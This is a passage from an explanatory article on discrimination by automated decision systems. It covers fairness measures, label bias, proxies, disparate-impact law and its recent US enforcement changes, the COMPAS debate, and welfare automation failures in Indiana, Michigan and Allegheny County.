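# Discrimination by automated decision systems: cases from welfare, search and content moderation

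## How software scores people and why groups fare differently

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people, or prepares one for an official to make. Welfare agencies use such systems to choose whose claims to investigate, search engines to choose which results and adverts to show, and social media companies to choose which comments to remove. A system discriminates when one group fares worse than another for reasons that the system's purpose does not justify. In many well-known cases, nobody intended the difference, and the software had no record of anyone's race or sex. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, because there are several reasonable ways to measure it and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

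### How a classifier works

Most of these systems contain a classifier, software that sorts cases into categories. For example, a welfare agency that wants to find fraud might start with cases its investigators have closed. Each case has a label, which records whether the investigators found fraud, and inputs, which are facts the agency will also know about new claimants, such as household size, reported income and recent changes of address. A training program then searches for the combination of inputs that best separates the fraud cases from the rest. A simple version gives each input a weight, such as a certain number of points for a new address or for an income that varies from month to month. Larger models combine thousands of inputs in ways that nobody could write out as a list of points, but the output is still a number.

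That number is the score. The agency compares each new claimant's score with a threshold. If the score passes it, the classifier flags the claimant as suspect, and an investigator opens a file. The threshold is a policy choice. A lower one catches more fraud but also leads to investigations of more honest people, and in practice the choice may depend on how many investigators the agency has. A classifier for online comments works the same way, with words as inputs and "abusive" or "not abusive" as the label.

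Before using the classifier, the agency tests it on closed cases that it kept out of the training data. This is good practice, but the test uses the same kind of labels as the training. If those labels are systematically wrong, the classifier will learn the error, and the test will count the resulting mistakes as correct predictions.

### One table, several kinds of fairness

Suppose the agency scores 1,000 claimants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and someone later learns the truth about each of them, which never happens in real life.

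| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and flagged (true positives) | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Honest but flagged (false positives) | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Cheating but missed (false negatives) | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Honest and left alone (true negatives) | 495 | 260 | 755 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from dividing one of these numbers by another.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
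|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group that truly cheats | 60 of 600 = 10% | 80 of 400 = 20% |
| Share of the group flagged | 90 of 600 = 15% | 120 of 400 = 30% |
| False positive rate: share of honest people flagged | 45 of 540 = 8.3% | 60 of 320 = 18.8% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 45 of 600 = 7.5% | 60 of 400 = 15% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who truly cheat | 45 of 90 = 50% | 60 of 120 = 50% |
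| Share of cheats caught | 45 of 60 = 75% | 60 of 80 = 75% |
| Share of unflagged people who truly cheat | 15 of 510 = 2.9% | 20 of 280 = 7.1% |

The classifier fails demographic parity, which requires it to flag equal shares of each group, because it flags 15% of group A and 30% of group B. It satisfies predictive parity exactly, because its precision is the same in both groups. Calibration is stricter than predictive parity, because it requires every score to correspond to the same probability of fraud in each group. If flagged and unflagged are treated as two scores, flagged people have a 50% chance of fraud in both groups, but unflagged people have a 2.9% chance in group A and a 7.1% chance in group B, so the classifier is not calibrated.

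The agency can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, even though an honest member of group B is more than twice as likely to be falsely accused as an honest member of group A. This happens because group B has a higher base rate of cheating. A classifier that catches cheats equally well in both groups therefore raises more flags in group B, and the false ones fall on a smaller pool of honest people. During the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, researchers proved that this problem is general.

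The false positive rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse. The share is calculated over everyone in the group, including cheats, so it understates the risk to an honest person, especially where the base rate is high. The base rate itself is a bigger worry. The 20% for group B is invented, but a real figure would come from the agency's own records, which may reflect where investigators have looked as much as who cheats.

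### Prejudice in the labels

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the steps of building a hiring model to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. They found that discrimination can enter at every step, including when the model learns from past examples. If an employer has unfairly given its disabled workers low ratings for years, the model cannot detect that the ratings were unfair.

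At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a member of staff wrote a program to make the first selection among applicants. He studied how the admissions staff graded candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it was making the entire first selection. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview whatever their academic record, and that the program had only reproduced an existing bias. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race.

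Labels can mislead even when the people assigning them are not prejudiced. Arrests are used as a proxy for offending, and detected fraud as a proxy for all fraud. Zanger-Tishler et al. (2024) cite research suggesting that in many such settings, including offending, the gap between the recorded label and the true one is not random.

### A badly chosen target

A label can also be accurate but the wrong thing to predict. The standard example comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments, and they use commercial software to pick the patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and training target of one widely used algorithm, which outsiders rarely see, together with the later health of the people it had scored. They studied 6,079 Black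 and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's costs in the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sick people cost more. They do, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, and strained relations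 between Black patients and the health system.

The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost, which it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a given score meant roughly the same cost in either group. But the same score did not correspond to the same level of illness in both groups.

To see how much this mattered, the team simulated a correction. They swapped healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure calls for caution because the swap relies on illnesses that a predictor would not know about in advance. In a more realistic test, the team trained new models that differed only in the label they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1%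 of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The illness model was modestly less accurate at identifying high-cost patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

The hospital could partly defend using cost by saying that the aim was to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues grant that cost was a defensible choice. But they note that these programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes prevent emergencies but raise spending on things like primary care, so illness or avoidable cost is closer to what they affect. The manufacturer seems to have accepted this. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

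The doctors who made the final enrollment decisions did little to correct the racial disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Thin records, single thresholds and feedback

Training records may also contain too few people from some groups. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with many excellent younger workers and a handful of excellent older ones whose backgrounds differ from theirs. The model will mostly learn what the younger workers have in common, and will undervalue the next good older applicant. Records can also lack detail. Employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university because that information costs them nothing, although it may reveal little about skill, and it works worst for groups whose members seldom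 get into well-regarded universities. More detailed data would help, but it costs money.

A single threshold can harm one group more than another even when every record is correct. Suppose our welfare agency treats a swing of more than 25% in monthly income as a sign of undeclared work. Honest office workers' pay varies by perhaps 5%, and honest farm labourers' pay by 30%, so the rule flags all of these labourers and none of the office workers. If most of the labourers are migrants, the rule creates a disparity by national origin. Separate thresholds for migrants and non-migrants would reduce it, but the law may forbid treating people differently by origin. A better input, such as how much income normally varies in a person's trade, avoids that problem.

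When software learns from the results of past inspections, it can make the earlier choice of whom to inspect look right. Take two districts with 1,000 claimants each, where 5% of the claimants in both cheat. Inspectors check 300 people in the north and 100 in the south, and find 15 cheats in the north and 5 in the south. If the agency records everyone it did not check as honest, the north appears to have a fraud rate of 1.5% and the south 0.5%. An agency using a classifier trained on those records will send still more inspectors north, and the north will again appear to have more fraud the next year. Obermeyer and colleagues mention the same problem in policing, where software predicts recorded crime and the record partly reflects which groups the police watch. The agency can avoid the problem by training only on cases it has checked, provided it chooses some of those cases at random.

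### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

Withholding protected characteristics from the software does not work well as a remedy, because other inputs carry the same information. These characteristics are traits, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. American developers mostly withhold them already. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, traces this habit to US equality law's commitment to formal colour-blindness.

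A proxy is an input that stands in for a trait missing from the system's data. Among the 1,000 claimants in the earlier example, 320 of the 400 people in group B might live in the north of the city, compared with only 60 of the 600 in group A. If the agency deletes the column that records the group, a classifier that adds points for a northern address will still treat the groups much as it would have with the column, because 84% of the 380 northerners belong to group B. Adding first language or type of housing would make the inputs match group membership more closely. Barocas (2019) calls this "redundant encodings" in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. At St George's, the application form had no question about race, and the program used surname and place of birth.

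Developers also can't simply delete the proxies, because many of them are useful. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that distance from home to work was one of its best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also indicate race, so Evolv stopped using it, though other companies did not. Barocas and Selbst, who describe the case, admit that there is no obvious way to decide how closely an input must be linked to a protected group before it becomes unacceptable, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

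Deleting a protected attribute such as race also leaves other sources of bias in place. The health algorithm had no data on race, and it was repaired by changing the label it was trained to predict, still without using race. Deletion also makes bias harder to measure, because nobody can fill in a table like the one above without records of group membership. The Commission for Racial Equality recognised this after the St George's case and recommended adding a question about racial origin to application forms.

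### The critics

Many general readers learned of these problems from Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund and left finance after the housing crash. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about models that help decide matters such as which teachers to fire and how long to imprison people. "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics," she writes, in a line quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2016). The models she considers dangerous are opaque to outsiders, reach very many people and can do those people serious harm. According to InfoQ's *Book Review*, she also observes that a model built for one problem can spread to other fields, and argues more generally that such models hurt the poor while making life easier for the well-off. Virginia Eubanks made a related case about welfare offices, and Safiya Noble about search engines.

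O'Neil's three traits help readers judge how much a bad model matters, but not whether it is unfair between groups, since a small agency with a published list of points could produce exactly the table above. The traits also help explain why errors last. Obermeyer and colleagues complain that researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from outside and guess at the mechanism.

Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) is the more technical work, and it is pessimistic about the law. American employers can defend a practice that harms a protected group by showing that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. The law can therefore deal with models that are "not good enough", as Barocas and Selbst put it in their testimony, but it can do little about models that are "too good", whose accurate predictions rest on advantages created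 by past discrimination.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It is fairly easy to spot in software because, as *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out, the program uses an input that indicates the group, and an inspector can establish this from the code or by experiment. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. US law calls the effect disparate impact. In the founding American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma for jobs in which it had little to do with competence, and so shut out Black employees.

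The outcome then depends on whether the rule can be justified. Under European Union law, it must serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, has worked in three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice serves a business need, and the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. That last step may be more promising against software than Barocas and Selbst's argument implies. Title VII did not cover the health algorithm, but that algorithm had a less discriminatory alternative that was almost as accurate.

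The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding whether a disparity is large enough to suggest discrimination. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally take that as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants has a ratio of 70%, and fails. The rule works poorly for fraud detection. In the invented welfare agency, 85% of group A and 70% of group B are not flagged. The ratio is 82%, which passes, although the classifier flags members of group B twice as often.

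### US federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The order told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC has since ordered the closure of pending complaints that allege only disparate impact (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, 2025).

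The order also targeted the rules under the same Act's Title VI, which bars race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, and the Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments followed in 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

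On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, the law covers only practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under that reading, almost any model that predicts something relevant would pass. The four-fifths rule may also be dropped, since the EEOC has sent its proposed repeal of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC's agenda had projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that, according to the EEOC, other agencies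 could keep using the guidelines.

None of this repeals the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* advises employers that workers can still sue under Title VII and state laws. People who depend on federally funded welfare programmes have less recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. Enforcement therefore depended on the agencies' willingness to apply those rules.

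## COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The hypothetical welfare agency's flags were equally reliable in both groups, but the agency flagged a larger share of honest people in one group than in the other. A dispute over the same pattern in American criminal courts produced much of the vocabulary and mathematics that people now use to argue about whether software is fair.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), derives the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. The company keeps its exact calculations secret. Courts use such scores to help set bail and, in some places, to help decide sentences and parole. The dispute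 began in May 2016, when *Machine Bias*, an article by the American newsroom ProPublica, argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

The reporters described their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They searched public records for new arrests and counted as a reoffender anyone booked into jail within two years for a new offence other than a traffic ticket or missed court hearing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anyone scoring 5 or above, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as flagged. The comparison of errors covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or White.

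| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders not flagged | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision: share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged as White defendants who did not reoffend. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have gone unflagged. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, but the ratio between them rose to about three to one.

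Criminal history explains only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for White ones. They were still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Northpointe answered in July 2016 that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. The last row of the table shows that a flag is about equally reliable for both groups. Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reported that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated by race. Chouldechova checked both claims on ProPublica's data and agreed.

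Northpointe and ProPublica also disagreed about samples. Northpointe objected that one of ProPublica's analyses made COMPAS look less accurate because it included people with less than two years of records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the analysis on the grounds that its statistical method took time into account. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) described a more serious mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica's records stopped on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It kept those people if they had been arrested again but dropped them if they had not, so its file contained 998 too many reoffenders.

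Correcting the error lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants, and lowers precision to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's defence, which relied on the same file, is slightly weaker because the gap in precision grows from four points to six. The rest of the debate mostly used the uncorrected figures, as do the calculations below.

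### Why both sides were right

Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic links the two findings. If a share p of a group of N people reoffend, and the tool flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of them, it produces TPR × p × N correct flags. If it also flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of everyone else, it produces FPR × (1 − p) × N false flags.

Precision, which she writes as PPV for positive predictive value, fixes the ratio of false flags to correct ones at (1 − PPV)/PPV. At 80% precision, for example, there is one false flag for every four correct ones. So the number of false flags must equal the number of correct flags times that ratio:

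FPR × (1 − p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × p

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people with reoffending rates of 50% and 20%, and its precision and true positive rate are both 80% in each group. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them. At 80% precision, it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 5%. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the tool's precision and true positive rate are the same in both.

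The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of reoffending, which a tool's designers cannot choose. If these odds differ between groups but precision is equal, the false positive rate, the true positive rate or both must differ.

The identity also gives a rough breakdown of the COMPAS gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.9 times the rate for White defendants. Black defendants' higher odds of rearrest contribute a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.38, while its slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces the ratio by about 15%. The difference in base rates is therefore the largest part of the gap, but it does not directly account for all of it.

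Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of the 28% it did miss, to equalise the false positive rates while keeping precision equal.

### The impossibility theorem

The identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

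- Calibration within groups: among people in a group who receive a given score, that share truly reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Under their theorem, a tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

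The proof starts from calibration, which implies that the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If one group has a base rate of 50% and the other 20%, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. This is possible only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that every reoffender gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets zero.

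When base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions, but such a score is useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of producing scores, including a judge's own estimates.

### What the theorem leaves open

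The theorem rules out meeting all the conditions exactly, but a tool that falls short of them can often improve on several at once. Suppose better information raises precision and the true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.9 in both groups of 1,000. The false positive rates fall from 20% and 5% to 10% and 2.5%. The gap between the groups halves, the tool wrongly flags fewer people, and a flag is still equally reliable in both groups, though the ratio of the two false positive rates is still four to one.

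A tool can even be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) describes how this is possible. Suppose the tool flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in each of the same two groups. It then flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 80% reoffend, and 320 in the second, of whom half reoffend. If flagged people receive scores of 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, and everyone else receives 20% and 6% respectively, every score is accurate, and a single threshold of, say, 40% produces the flags. This does not contradict the theorem, because its balance conditions compare average scores, not the shares of people above a threshold. But precision is 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, as the identity requires.

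How much inequality in precision to accept is therefore a practical question. If COMPAS had made both kinds of error at the same rates for Black defendants as it did for White defendants, its precision would have been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may sometimes be the best option, and she found that allowing even a small difference makes many more combinations of error rates possible. One way to achieve these combinations is to use a different cut-off for each race, which carries legal risks.

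Later work on how models learn also makes Northpointe's defence look less impressive. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings, ordinary training without attention to fairness produces scores that are calibrated by group. A developer who reports calibration may therefore have shown only that the model was competently trained. They also proved that the closer such a score comes to the best achievable, the more strongly it violates the conditions on error rates.

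### Which measure matters

The most influential objection to ProPublica's approach is that error rates can differ between groups even when everyone is treated equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a group may have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or only because it has a higher base rate.

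Suppose a hypothetical court detains everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 50%, using a tool that estimates those chances correctly. Each defendant has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people have the higher chance, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 do. The court treats people with the same risk alike, but it detains 33% of non-reoffenders in group A and 11% in group B, and it releases 25% of reoffenders in group A and 57% in group B. These gaps match the COMPAS pattern, and they come entirely from the different mix of high-risk and low-risk people in each group.

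Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Bias shows up in decisions at the margin, where a biased decision-maker detains people from one group but would release equally risky people from another. But error rates average over everyone, including people whose cases were never close. Precision has a similar weakness, which will matter for the outcome test in the British welfare case.

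Some philosophers questioned the fairness measures themselves. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, questioned whether both sides of the trade-off capture something important, and argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, built a case in which the measures can conflict even when base rates are equal. Each person gets a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the marked chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

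In an example from Hedden, each person in two rooms has a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 75% and 8 have coins marked 12.5%. In room B, 10 people have coins marked 60% and 10 have coins marked 40%. If the coins land heads exactly as often as marked, each room has 10 heads among 20 people. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. Hedden argues that the algorithm treats nobody unfairly, since it uses the only relevant fact about each person and ignores the room. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, it violates all except calibration, so he concludes that the other ten cannot be necessary for fairness.

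The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Hedden grants that violating a fairness measure can still be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair. He also admits that race, unlike a room, shapes the lives from which the inputs come and has a history of oppression behind it. He advises looking for remedies outside the algorithm as well, for instance in criminal justice reform or in how courts use a score.

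The reply *People Are Not Coins*, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concedes that the criteria are not necessary for every system but holds that Hedden's argument does not apply to most systems in use. The criteria may still be necessary for some of the most common ones. The two kinds of prediction are certainly very different. The mark on a coin gives the true chance for that coin, while a COMPAS score reflects what happened to other people with similar answers.

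Calibration, the one criterion that Hedden did not reject, also has critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring does not by itself strike people as unfair bias, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Among the people it rated high risk in Broward County, 61.2% of men and only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who took the rating at face value would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use.

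*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by the law professor Deborah Hellman, is the best-known defence of judging fairness by a system's errors. Hellman argues that precision and calibration bear on what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is mostly about what the judge does, and the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of a crime but find him liable in a civil suit, because a wrongful conviction is far worse than a wrongful award of damages.

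Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly flagged as high risk, and White defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low risk. Chouldechova showed how this could affect punishment, using a simple rule under which flagged defendants receive the maximum penalty and the rest receive the minimum. If the two penalties differ by ten months, the COMPAS error rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about two months longer on average than White defendants. A false positive may do little harm if a flag instead leads to help, such as a place on a treatment programme.

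The infra-marginality objection applies to Hellman's ratio too. In the imaginary court, the ratio is 1.3 for group A and 0.2 for group B, although the court weighs errors the same way in every case. Hellman accepts that the ratio can mislead, and treats a difference between groups as grounds for suspicion, not proof of unfairness. Such a difference may mean that the data are biased, or that the tool is adding to an earlier injustice.

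Hellman's preferred remedy is better prediction, which the two camps can largely agree on. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to holding everyone to a single threshold of risk. COMPAS had plenty of room to improve. It ranked the risks of two random defendants in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hellman suggests letting the software use race to decide which other inputs to rely on, because unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black ones. She argues that American constitutional law restricts this less than developers assume.

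Ten years after *Machine Bias*, there is still no agreement on which fairness measure to use. Most philosophers who have examined the statistical criteria doubt that more than a few are necessary for fairness, and none has turned out to be sufficient. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that governance frameworks and ethical guidelines give little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness, and that they often criticize a tool for one failing without addressing what would be lost under an alternative design.

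### Arrests as a record of crime

All these measures compare the score with an outcome, and the outcome in the COMPAS data is a new arrest. Many offenders are never identified. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, every row after the first in ProPublica's table could mislead.

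Flags can be equally precise when judged by rearrests but not when judged by actual reoffending. Suppose 60% of flagged people in each of two groups are arrested again, and all of those arrested are guilty. If the police catch 80% of flagged people who reoffend in group A but only 60% in group B, then 75% of flagged people in group A reoffended, compared with 100% in group B. The arrest data would still make the flags look equally reliable. Northpointe's defence has this weakness if the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. ProPublica's error rates are open to the same doubt, since some of the people it counted as wrongly flagged may have reoffended without being caught.

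Hellman notes that the legal scholar Sandra Mayson has proposed predicting only arrests for serious violent crime, where biased policing is less likely to distort the record. The fairness measures would still conflict, and such arrests are much rarer and harder to predict. COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, which ProPublica also tested. Only 21% of the Black defendants and 17% of the White defendants flagged by this score were arrested for a violent offence within two years. The false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants.

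## Welfare automation in the United States: Indiana, Michigan and Allegheny County

Welfare records are skewed, like the arrest data behind COMPAS, which partly reflect where the police look. They mostly describe people who have asked the state for help, so a county's databases hold long records on families that use public services but none on families that pay for a private therapist or drug clinic. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks built her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) on this observation. She argues that software running on such records watches and punishes the poor because they are the people in the records. She also says, in a line quoted in Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026), that Americans "manage the individual poor" to escape a shared responsibility for ending poverty.

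### Mass error in Indiana and Michigan

One of Eubanks's cases is Indiana, which in 2006 gave a group of companies led by IBM a ten-year contract, worth more than $1 billion, to run applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Online forms and call centres replaced caseworkers who had known the families they served. An applicant who missed a phone appointment, or whose faxed document was lost, could lose benefits for "failure to cooperate". Eubanks reports that Indiana refused over a million applications in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before, and that the error rate for food stamps rose from 5.9% in 2006 to 19.4% in 2008.

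Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in 2009 and sued the company. The state's courts found IBM in material breach and awarded Indiana $128 million, less about $50 million that the state owed IBM. In a separate case, *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the refusal notices were unconstitutional because they did not properly explain the reasons for refusal.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its old computers with the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. The system accused people of fraud, and one of its worst faults was that it spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks. If a worker earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other seven, MiDAS would credit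 her with $600 in every week and treat her reports as false.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's account on the agency's website and gave her ten days to answer. Because MiDAS searched back six years, many of the people it questioned had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in. If she didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The agency could demand up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. She had thirty days to appeal, but according to Gilman the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address or not at all, and it left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

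Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. A later review of over 22,000 of its decisions found no fraud in 93% of them. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy. The agency stopped the automatic decisions in 2015, and in 2017 the legislature required human involvement in such decisions. A class action against the agency settled for $20 million in 2024, and two contractors paid $120,000 and $60,000 to settle another suit. A further settlement, for $55 million, was awaiting approval in April 2025.

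The error figures for both states combine all claimants, so they cannot show whether one group fared worse than another. If 93% of the accusations were wrong in every group, MiDAS would have satisfied predictive parity. The figures do show widespread errors affecting people who had little money to live on while they appealed. The main legal argument was therefore about due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing, rather than discrimination.

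### How the Allegheny tool scores a family

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the dispute is about racial disparity. Since August 2016, the county's Department of Human Services has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's 1.2 million residents, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child.

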